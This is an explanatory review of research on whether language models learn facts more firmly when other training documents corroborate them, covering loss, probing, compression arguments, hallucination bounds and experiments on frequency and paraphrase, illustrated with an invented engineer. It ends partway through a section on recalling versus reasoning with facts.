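# Whether language models represent and exploit mutual consistency among facts in training text

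## What would it mean for a language model to use consistency among facts?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. It can write answers, essays or code by choosing words one at a time from those probabilities. Most of what it can state about the world comes from its training documents, which overlap a great deal. Some copy one another, some report the same fact on separate evidence, and others contain different facts that fit together or clash. Researchers would like to know whether a model learns a claim more firmly because other documents support it, beyond the effect of seeing the claim often, and whether it represents related facts in a way that makes them consistent with one another.

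### How a model learns from text

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the string "so long and thanks for" as an example: a good model gives "all" a high probability as the next token and "wasn't" a low one. In pretraining, the first stage, the network works through an enormous body of text, and at each position the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

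loss = −log p(actual next token | tokens so far)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the trainable numbers in the network, to lower the loss. The formula has no term for truth or for agreement with other documents, though lowering the loss might still require a model to keep track of which facts agree. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

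Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new text, usually much less than it was first trained on. Experimenters rely on it because few can afford to pretrain a large model several times.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into a prediction, so they change with every input. The weights are fixed once training ends, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes only the activations. Training on a document does change the weights, so any lasting effect of one document on another would have to be stored there.

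Researchers look for information in a model's activations with a probe, which is a simple classifier. They collect sentences with known labels, such as "true" and "false", run each through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the label from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the label can be recovered from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work on word representations in 2015.

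### Three documents about one person

An invented engineer, Marta Velling, appears in three documents. An encyclopedia entry gives her birth year as 1961, a university's alumni list gives her graduation year as 1983, and a newspaper story dated 31 December 2008 gives her age as 47.

If fifty websites copy the encyclopedia entry, some word for word and some in paraphrase, the birth year appears fifty-one times, but anyone who knew about the copying would be no surer of it than before. This is repetition, the same claim again with no new evidence. Developers remove some of it by deleting duplicate pages, but loose paraphrases can survive. Machine-written training text may be adding more. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix for which a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic web, code and science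 text. To the extent that such text rewords existing pages, it repeats their claims without adding evidence.

Corroboration is support from a separate document. A civil registry that listed Velling's birth year as 1961 would corroborate the encyclopedia, provided that neither had copied the other. The alumni list also corroborates it without mentioning 1961, because people who graduated in 1983 at the usual age were born around 1961. This support is only partial, since Velling might have started university at thirty.

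The newspaper story goes further and logically implies the encyclopedia's birth year, because anyone aged 47 on the last day of 2008 was born in 1961. A word search could easily miss this, since the story never puts "1961" near her name.

Agreement within one document is a different case. Suppose the encyclopedia entry adds that Velling graduated in 1983, aged 22. To predict "22", a model needs only the text already in its context and some arithmetic, and it can do the whole calculation in its activations. The three separate documents appear at different points in training, perhaps trillions of tokens apart, so the model can connect them only through its weights. This distinction can blur in practice because some developers pack unrelated documents into one training sequence. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), a set of models trained on annotated Wikipedia text, limits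 each sequence to a single document for this reason.

Claims are mutually consistent when they can all be true together and some of them make others more probable. Velling's three documents are consistent in this sense. They would still be consistent if she had understated her age by five years as a young woman and every later record had relied on what she said. Consistency with other text therefore doesn't guarantee truth. Frequency is different from both, since the wrong year could appear in a thousand copies and the correct year in a single registry entry.

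### Representing consistency and exploiting it

"Using" consistency could mean two things. A model *represents* consistency if something inside it tracks which claims fit together. Its activations might differ in a regular way between "Velling, born in 1961, was 47 at the end of 2008" and the same sentence with 52 instead of 47, and the same difference might appear for other people and other kinds of fact. A model *exploits* consistency if the fit between claims changes what it learns or predicts. After training on the newspaper story, it might give 1961 a higher probability, or its prediction might change less when a stray page gives the year as 1958.

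Evidence that a model represents consistency among facts does not show that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a successful probe as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not that it uses the property. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may have detected something correlated with it, such as word frequency. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a probe could still learn to recover a property that never varied in the model's training data and was therefore useless for the task.

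*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into many component features and ranks them in two ways, by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly they move the model's own true-or-false answer. Altering the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Some features affected both.

Establishing use therefore takes an intervention. In one method, amnesic probing, the experimenter deletes the part of an activation *h* that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

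h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting information from a model makes its answers worse, that information was contributing to them. Barez and colleagues warn that the result is ambiguous if nothing changes, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, copies the relevant component of the model's activations from one input to another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The same caution applies to truth directions, which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) investigates how these directions arise.

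A model could also exploit consistency without representing it distinctly. Training on Velling's age could raise the probability of 1961 through general date arithmetic, even if the model has no internal signal that the facts agree. So a failed probe would not rule out exploitation. The most direct evidence for it comes from changing the training text and measuring what the model learns.

Even that evidence needs careful interpretation, because a model can link two words without learning how they are related. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on invented facts, each written in ten paraphrases. After training on ordinary narrative text, the models ranked the right answer well above the alternatives, but they gave it almost the same probability when the sentence denied the fact. Velling's documents put 1961, 1983 and 47 close to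 her name, so a model could associate all three numbers with her without learning the subtraction that connects them.

### Why frequency gets in the way

The simplest study would count how much support each fact gets from other facts in the training text, then check whether a finished model recalls the well-supported facts better. It almost certainly would, but that would be little evidence that the model uses consistency, because well-supported facts also tend to be stated more often. For example, people with many pages about them have their birth years mentioned more often, and the same pages contain the ages, school dates and anniversaries that support those years.

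Frequency could account for large differences in recall. Gottesman and colleagues tested their models on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects. The models answered 7.4% correctly overall, but 66% where the subject and the answer often appeared together in training. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) attributes unreliable recall largely to how prevalent a fact is, and otherwise to factors that are "poorly understood". Corroboration may be one of those factors, but a correlation between corroboration and recall would not show that it is.

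Correcting statistically for frequency is difficult because mentions are hard to count. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that refer to "the team", and adding nicknames brings in sentences about the city of Buffalo. When Gottesman and colleagues compared methods of finding passages that mention a given subject, the precision of string searches fell as low as 27%, compared with more than 97% for an index that resolves who or what each phrase refers to. Missed mentions are probably most numerous for the best-documented subjects, where an effect of support would show up.

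Conversely, some of what looks like an effect of frequency may be an effect of support from other facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which compares recall with the number of times a model has been trained on each fact in Wikipedia, notes that models usually do not learn facts in isolation, since other facts can carry enough information for a correct answer or an educated guess. For example, the newspaper story about Velling determines the year exactly, but a program that counts sentences containing both "Velling" and "1961" scores it as zero.

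### What a clean experiment has to hold fixed

The solution is for experimenters to write the training text themselves. Barez and colleagues consider controlled changes to training data the strongest kind of evidence, but say they are usually too expensive at realistic scale. This is why much of the work uses small models or fine-tuning on invented facts.

For Velling, an experimenter could train three copies of the same model on text that differs only in the newspaper story. The story would give her age as 47 in the first copy's text, her age as 52 in the second's, which implies a birth year of 1956, and her height in the third's. The encyclopedia entry would appear equally often in all three. The experimenter would then compare the probability that each copy assigns to 1961 as her birth year. If the first copy assigns 1961 a higher probability than the third does, that is an effect of corroboration.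 If the second assigns it a lower probability than the third does, that is an effect of contradiction. The experimenter would repeat the comparison for several hundred invented people.

The height story equalises the number of tokens. Without it, the supported fact would come with more text about Velling, and the model would get extra training on her name.

Style needs the same treatment, because the form of the training text can determine whether a model can retrieve a fact at all. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tests models on 300 facts that appeared in training only as plain statements. When all the other target facts were also plain statements, the models produced none of the 300 in response to a list-style request. When a fifth of the target facts (none of them among the 300) were written as requests, the models produced 74% of the 300, although training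 included no new mentions of those facts or new evidence for them.

The effect of varied wording is harder to separate from that of support. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model twenty invented facts in sequence. When they trained each fact as one sentence repeated in two formats, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact. Those examples included consequences of the fact as well as rewordings, but a follow-up on single facts suggests that the gain came from variety rather than support. Varied recall and paraphrase prompts, with no worked consequences, shrank the gap between stating a fact and using it from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4.

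*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) isolates the effect of varying the context in which a fact appears. Its facts are arbitrary pairs of tokens, inserted into one to nine of ten artificial templates. In some designs, a model trained on each fact in very few templates could not recall it in a new one, however long it trained. Corroboration cannot be the cause, because no pair bears on any other. An experiment on corroboration therefore has to keep the variety of contexts equal while varying how much the facts support each other.

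The number of rival answers is the easiest thing to overlook. Imagine a hundred pages about Velling, of which fifty give 1961 and the other fifty are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A model that only does frequency matching, giving each answer the probability with which it appeared, assigns 0.5 to 1961 and 0.05 to each wrong year. It beats any single rival ten to one without the slightest preference for the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removes the illusion by adding up all the rivals:

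correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each false answer)]

For the hundred pages, frequency matching scores exactly 0.5 on this measure, however many wrong years there are. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. Frequency and format were fixed, and only the structure of the errors varied. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat a single wrong one in 87.4% of comparisons, and the correct share was 59.0%.

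### Why the answer matters

Web text contains many errors, some random and some coherent. Random errors vary independently from page to page, so one page might give Velling's birth year as 1958 and another as 1964. Coherent errors follow one rule everywhere, as when a group of related pages moves her birth year five years earlier and adjusts her age and school dates to match. If models give weight to corroboration, random errors should have less influence because nothing else in the training text supports them, and a model could end up more accurate than its average source. Coherent errors support one another, so a model might still learn them.

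The 59.0% figure was for random errors. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, Krestnikov found no preference for the correct answer at any model size in the main experiments, with a correct share of 48.8% at 86 million parameters. Models did favor the correct answer over one single-rule corruption of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The preference for correct answers was weak even where it appeared, and these are small models trained on artificial mathematics, so the figures may not hold for commercial systems. But they suggest that cleaning training data on the assumption that wrong documents disagree with one another could miss coordinated errors.

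## Does next-token prediction reward tracking which facts agree?

Agreement among documents can lower the pretraining loss only by making text easier to predict. When a fact is mentioned thousands of times, counting how often each answer appears predicts the text about as well as knowing which answer is true. Working out the truth can improve predictions considerably when a fact is mentioned only two or three times, provided the errors in the text are not consistent with one another.

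### The loss is lowest at the training frequencies

Suppose ten documents contain the words "Marta Velling was born in", followed by 1961 in six of them and 1958 in the other four. If a model gives 1961 a probability of q and 1958 the remainder, its average loss on the year is

loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A model that gave 1961 a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.98, because its higher loss on the four documents that give 1958 would outweigh its lower loss on the other six. These values don't depend on when she was born, so 0.6 would still be the best prediction for 1961 even if 1958 were correct.

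Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the general result for contexts that recur in the training text:

average loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is given the context, and training cannot change it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the mismatch between the observed frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two are identical, which is frequency matching. A real model can approach zero but not reach it, because its output function gives every token some probability, even tokens that never follow the context.

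Models can also exaggerate differences in frequency. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses product recommenders built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It finds that small differences in frequency can lead to disproportionate differences in what the system recommends. A probability above 0.6 for 1961 would therefore not by itself show that a model had worked out which year was true.

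Frequency matching hurts accuracy wherever an error is common. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false output, because a model may replicate the factual errors in its training text after pretraining.

However, the result covers only contexts that recur word for word, and most long passages occur only once. For those, the observed frequency of the actual next token is 1, so a model could reach the lowest possible training loss by memorising everything. But memorisation doesn't determine what the model should predict on a page it has never seen. The best prediction there is the probability of each token given everything the earlier text reveals, and finding it can involve working out which claims are true.

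### When working out the truth improves prediction

In a hypothetical example, each source gives the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong answers at random, so each wrong answer has a 4% chance of being given. Before any reports come in, all eleven answers are equally likely to be correct.

If one source reports X, the probability that X is true is 0.6 / (0.6 + 10 × 0.04), which is 0.6. If a second, independent source also reports X, the probability becomes

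0.6² / (0.6² + 10 × 0.04²) = 0.36 / 0.376 ≈ 0.96

When two independent sources are both wrong, they seldom give the same wrong answer, so agreement between independent sources is strong evidence that their answer is right. A source that copied the first would report X whether or not X was true, so its report leaves the probability of X at 0.6.

A language model has to predict what the next source will say, which is a different quantity. The next independent source will say X with probability 0.6 if X is true and 0.04 if it is false, so the prediction averages the two:

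| Reports of X so far | Probability that X is true | Probability that the next source says X |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 0.38 |
| One, plus a copy of it | 60% | 0.38 |
| Two independent | 96% | 0.58 |
| Three independent | 99.7% | 0.60 |

Next-token prediction rewards a model for raising its probability of X from 0.38 to 0.58 after the second independent report. A model that treated that report as a copy would stay at 0.38, and its expected loss on the next source's answer would be about 0.08 higher. A model that matched the frequencies in the two reports so far would do far worse, because it would give X a probability of 1 and its loss would be infinite if the third source disagreed.

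The reward for inferring the truth shrinks as reports accumulate. After a thousand reports, about six hundred would say X, and a model that simply matched that frequency would predict the next one almost as well as a model that had inferred the truth. Even complete certainty about X would justify only a 0.6 probability that the next report says X, because 40% of sources get it wrong. A model that could infer from a document whether its source was reliable would do better.

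The reward also depends on the errors being random. If there were only one wrong answer and every mistaken source gave it, two independent reports of X would make X only 69% probable, and the prediction for the next source would move from 0.52 to 0.54. The reduction in expected loss would be less than a hundredth of the reduction with ten wrong answers.

A document can support X without mentioning it. If a model can work out Velling's birth year from the newspaper story, the story helps it as much as a second encyclopedia would. A model that can't work it out will learn two unrelated numbers.

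Telling independent reports from copies is a hard problem that database researchers worked on before large language models existed. One of their main clues was the shared mistake. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two sources list the same wrong capital for an American state. That match is about 49 times as likely if one source copied the other as it is if they worked independently. But using this clue requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who copied whom. The paper's algorithm starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate, then re-estimates copying, truth and accuracy in turn until the estimates converge.

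This circular procedure can settle on wrong answers. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) describes data in which groups of copying sources dominated the answers and so looked accurate. This made the sources with the true values look inaccurate. In one set of twenty mistakes, knowing each source's real trustworthiness would have corrected ten, and knowing the copying relationships would have corrected two more. In seven of the remaining eight, more than half of the sources gave the wrong value.

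*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied a similar idea to 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The researchers gave their program an explicit variable for each source's accuracy. A language model has no such variable built in, so it would develop an equivalent only if that helped it predict text.

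### Prediction as compression

We can also put the argument in terms of storage. A program can use a language model to compress a file with arithmetic coding. It starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the file. The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities of the actual tokens, and the program stores one binary number inside that range. Wider ranges need fewer digits, so a token with probability p adds about −log₂ p bits, or one bit for a probability of 0.5 and two for 0.25. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that this number of bits is the training loss in different units. Lowering the loss therefore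 makes the compressed file smaller.

The recipient of the file cannot decompress it without the model. The minimum description length principle therefore charges for both, and prefers whichever model gives the smallest total:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data with the model's help

This is a two-part code, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* illustrates with nine ready-made codes. The sender uses log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits to state which of the nine fits the data best, then encodes the data with that one. The statement is the same length however long the data are, so with enough data, choosing a better code saves more bits than the statement adds.

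Related facts offer the same kind of saving. If Velling's birth year, her graduation year and the year of her fiftieth birthday could each be any of 100 years, storing one would take log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and storing all three separately would take about 20. If everyone graduated at 22, the birth year would determine the other two, so the model would need only 6.6 bits plus the rules "add 22" and "add 50". The rules are the same for everyone, so the model has to store them only once. If they took 1,000 bits, the total saving would exceed that after 76 people. Looser links save less, because if graduation ages were spread evenly over four values, each person would need two more bits, for a total of 8.6.

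Random errors don't allow this saving. If a website makes up three dates separately, they take the full 20 bits because no rule derives one from another. If another website lists all three dates five years too early, they take 6.6 bits because the same rules connect them as connect the true dates. These consistent false dates save exactly as many bits as the true ones. A model that already stored the true dates could use even fewer bits by storing "subtract five" once for the whole website.

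Krestnikov applied this reasoning to text that contains a true system and a false one in equal amounts. An ideal coder has to encode the rules of each system, which system each document follows, and any answers the rules leave undetermined. Krestnikov therefore predicted that correct answers would become more probable relative to random errors but not relative to coherent ones. The main results roughly fit this prediction, but two experiments designed to confirm that compression was the mechanism did not.

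The prediction also does not follow from compression alone. If half of the answers are wrong in unpredictable ways, the shortest code gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, matching its frequency. Compression is a reason to learn the rule behind the correct answers, which a model can then apply to unseen problems, but not to give those answers more probability than their frequency. Any excess presumably comes from differences between a real model and an ideal coder.

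### From an ideal coder to a real model

One difference is that ordinary training minimises only the second part of the two-part code, the length of the data given the model. Apart from mild penalties on large weights, it does not penalise the length of the model's own description, so it puts little pressure on a model with spare capacity to store three dates as one.

Experiments by Delétang and colleagues illustrate how much that omission can matter. They compressed the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, reduced the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Including the weights, at two bytes each, brought Chinchilla's total to 14,008%. The lowest total in their comparison was 17.7%, from a model with 3.2 million weights that they had trained on the first tenth of the file.

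That accounting puts Chinchilla at a disadvantage, because its weights also serve to predict a great deal of other text. Prequential coding instead sends the training program in place of the weights. The recipient trains an identical model while decoding, and the code length of each new piece of text is the loss of a model trained on everything before it. Under this code, a model that learned Velling's birth year from one document and used it to predict her age in a later one would save bits. Delétang and colleagues describe the method but did not use it, because it would have required a great deal of computation for their models.

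These compression results don't show whether tracking agreement among facts helps prediction, because a model could compress this well with or without connecting related facts. The weights stayed fixed during the test, and the models coded each 2,048-byte chunk without seeing any other, so one article could not help to predict the next. Any benefit Chinchilla got from agreement among documents was therefore already in its weights, and the test can't separate it from the benefit of knowing grammar, stock phrases and perhaps memorised passages, since its training data included Wikipedia.

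Researchers can design training objectives that also count the bits needed to describe the model's weights, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) does for transformers. The number of bits depends on a prior over the weights, so which model counts as simplest depends partly on the prior the designer chooses.

The order of the training text creates another difficulty. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, works on one small batch at a time. Developers shuffle their documents, so the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper story about Velling will usually fall in different batches. Each update makes the current batch more probable, regardless of its effect on later documents. The first update could store 1961 in a form that the age calculation can use, or in a form that only completes the sentence "Velling was born in", and the loss on that batch does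 not favour the first. Over millions of people, updates might still come to favour the first form, because it lowers the loss on both kinds of document.

The strength of that pressure depends on how much the model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, where there is nothing to generalise, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower figure of about 2 bits from experiments with synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for transformers trained on random labels.

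At 2 bits per weight, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 810 billion bits. Three separately stored years for each of the world's eight billion people would take 160 billion bits. A large model could therefore do without the rule if dates were all it had to learn. But 810 billion bits is only about a twentieth of a bit for each of the model's 15 trillion training tokens, so it can memorise only a small part of its text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise, which suggests that limited capacity pushes them towards shared rules. Limited capacity could also lead a model to leave out the dates of obscure people, since they contribute little to the average loss.

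### Facts that appear only once

Matching frequencies has a further consequence for facts that the text hardly mentions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will generate falsehoods, even when every statement in its training text is true. In outline,

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

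The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. The share of these facts that appears exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, of how much the sample is missing. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of those in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated model gives statements about as much probability as their frequency in natural text warrants, so it must give some probability to new birthday statements. Nothing in the sample indicates which of these are true, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all the new birthday statements the model generates are false.

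Training pushes models towards calibration because miscalibration raises the loss. Kalai and colleagues show this by taking all the statements that a model gives a probability above some threshold. They multiply those probabilities by a factor slightly above or below 1, then rescale all the model's probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, one of the two changes lowers the loss, and further training should find it.

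The argument applies to models straight from pretraining. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which makes it less calibrated in this sense but more accurate. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training text is large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless we assume something about how probable those statements are.

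*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miao and Kearns also repeated some training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. Repeating as few as 5% of the training examples reduced falsehoods by up to 40%, in experiments that included fine-tuned language models. Repetition can therefore make a model's output more accurate without adding any evidence.

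Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or that follow from a rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. A fact stated only once can also be an exception if other documents support it. The proof in the 2025 paper assumes that each question's correct answer is random and independent of the others, and Velling's dates violate that assumption. If only one page states her birth year but a newspaper gives her age, the year can be found by subtraction, and the bound no longer implies that a calibrated model must get it wrong.

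## Are facts with varied support learned more firmly than facts that are only repeated?

Models recall a fact better when it appears more often in training, and they can usually use it in more ways when it appears in varied forms. Neither result shows that evidence from separate documents helps, because most experiments vary the wording of a claim without adding evidence for it. Studies also differ in how they measure firmness. Some test whether a model can recall a fact, some whether it can reason with the fact, and some whether it still knows the fact after further training.

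### Recall rises with the number of mentions

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence counted as relevant. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

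On a second question set, people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also tested causation by training a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a long way on questions that had had many relevant documents and barely changed on questions that had had few, which both versions answered poorly.

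This is good evidence that mentions matter, but the deletion removed copies, independent reports and documents containing supporting facts together. The count is also imprecise. The researchers read 300 documents that had been counted as relevant and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

More direct evidence about support from other facts comes from questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. For these questions, the number of documents about the subject alone did not predict accuracy. If general coverage of Marta Velling helped a model learn her birth year, we might expect at least a weak relationship. But most pages about a person contain nothing that bears on her birth year, so this comparison could easily miss an effect of the few that do.

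Measurements from 2025 found the same dependence on frequency. *From Data to Knowledge* trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million weights, on Wikipedia and gave them a multiple-choice test. They scored 26% to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 counted mentions and 79% to 89% on the rest. The paper fits the results with a curve:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + mentions)^α

The exponent α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120 across the models. At 0.120, a tenfold increase in mentions cuts the error rate by about a quarter. With no mentions, the curve still gives 12% accuracy. The paper suggests that the count missed some mentions or that the models worked out some answers from other facts. Lucky guesses would have the same effect, so the 12% doesn't measure corroboration.

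Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how well OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, recalled 1,197 facts in twelve languages during training. By 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. Frequency predicted the recall of individual facts less well. For each language, the researchers found the document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English, a cut-off of 108 documents classified 82% of facts correctly. In Catalan, the best cut-off was 2,506 documents, which classified only 63% correctly, largely because the model recalled 384 facts that appeared in fewer documents than that.

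Liu and colleagues trace many such exceptions to English text, where the same facts are more common. An English page that helps a model answer in Catalan may only repeat the fact in another language rather than add separate support. The transfer was also small and mostly limited to relations that involve names, which languages with the same alphabet often spell alike.

### How a model gains and loses a fact

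A language model can forget even very common facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their model with a billion weights every 20,000 steps. Between tests, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared at least a thousand times in the text it trained on in that interval, and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this step by step. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage appeared either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, with the ten appearances being either identical copies or paraphrases. They then tracked the log probability of a target phrase in three kinds of sentence: one taken from the passage, a rewording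 of it, and a new sentence that required combining several of the passage's statements.

The log probability jumped over the next few steps after each exposure, then sank as the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain survived:

share retained after t steps = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log probability, "before" is the moment before the first exposure, and "peak" is the high point after the last exposure. The share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as it would between steps 1,000 and 10,000, unless it had already lost everything.

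On this account, a model learns a fact only if it sees the next mention before it has lost what it gained from the last one. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between mentions that still allows learning the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train. They also say that the threshold probably varies with the number of related facts in the training text. That would be an effect of corroboration if the related facts supported the one being learned, but their experiment did not vary the number of related facts.

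Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, but their gains usually faded faster. At the checkpoint with 500 billion tokens, the slope of the forgetting line was 0.25 after copies and 0.23 after paraphrases for reworded sentences, and 0.20 and 0.15 for sentences that combined statements. By step 2,000 the total gains were similar. At the latest checkpoint, after 1.5 trillion tokens, paraphrases no longer had an advantage for reworded sentences, and for combined ones the gains faded faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after copies (0.16). This is only modest evidence that varied wording protects a fact from being forgotten.

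The benefit of paraphrasing also depends on model size and batch size. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating a source text unchanged improved performance for about 20 exposures, then the model overfitted and performance dropped sharply. Paraphrasing extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights. With large batches, the unchanged text did nearly as well, probably because each step mixed in more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting. With small batches, paraphrases improved factual learning in the larger models. Paraphrasing a claim can therefore help by preventing overfitting, regardless of how well supported the claim is.

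### Why varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve

In the best-known experiment on varied wording, Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, varying in wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Accuracy was 41% with five rewordings in a fixed sentence order and 70% with five shufflings of the same sentences.

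Probes suggest why. When every person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, a probe could hardly recover the employer from the model's activations until the word just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have associated the employer with the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, a probe could recover all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text, so the model had associated them with the person's name.

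Corroboration cannot explain the improvement, because the five biographies repeat the same claims and Allen-Zhu and Li chose most of the attributes independently. Knowing someone's university, for example, doesn't help predict her birth date. The only exception is the city where a person works, which is always determined by the employer. Yet the models answered questions about this attribute least well, because they tended to associate the city with the company rather than with the person. A model can apparently exploit the link between two facts to predict its training text and still be worse at answering a direct question.

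A model can get better at retrieving a fact even when the text about that fact stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with varied biographies and fine-tuned the model on questions about that group. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The new biographies contained no evidence about the original people, so the model seems to have learned from them a better way to store biographical facts in general.

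In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, facts in the form of requests similarly helped the model retrieve other facts that appeared only as statements. When 5% of the target facts were in that form, the model produced 38% of the statement-only test facts in response to a list-style request. Using reworded statements for that 5% instead barely helped, and the model produced only 0.3% of the test facts.

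Variety can also slow learning. Behnia and colleagues gave each artificial fact roughly the same number of exposures but spread them over different numbers of templates. After about 3,000 training steps, facts that had appeared in an intermediate number of templates were the easiest to recall in a new one. Facts in many templates took longer to learn but had caught up by 16,000 steps.

The researchers then froze everything except the output layer of a model trained on varied text, and retrained that layer on text with little variety. The model still recalled facts perfectly in new templates. This suggests that variety had helped the rest of the network separate a fact from the words around it. That separation is useful whether or not the fact is true or well supported.

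### Recalling a fact and reasoning with it

A model that can recall a fact may still be unable to use it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* tested LLaMA 3 8B on pairs of invented facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lions. After fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of each fact, the model answered every simple question correctly. But it got only 38.8% right when questions combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

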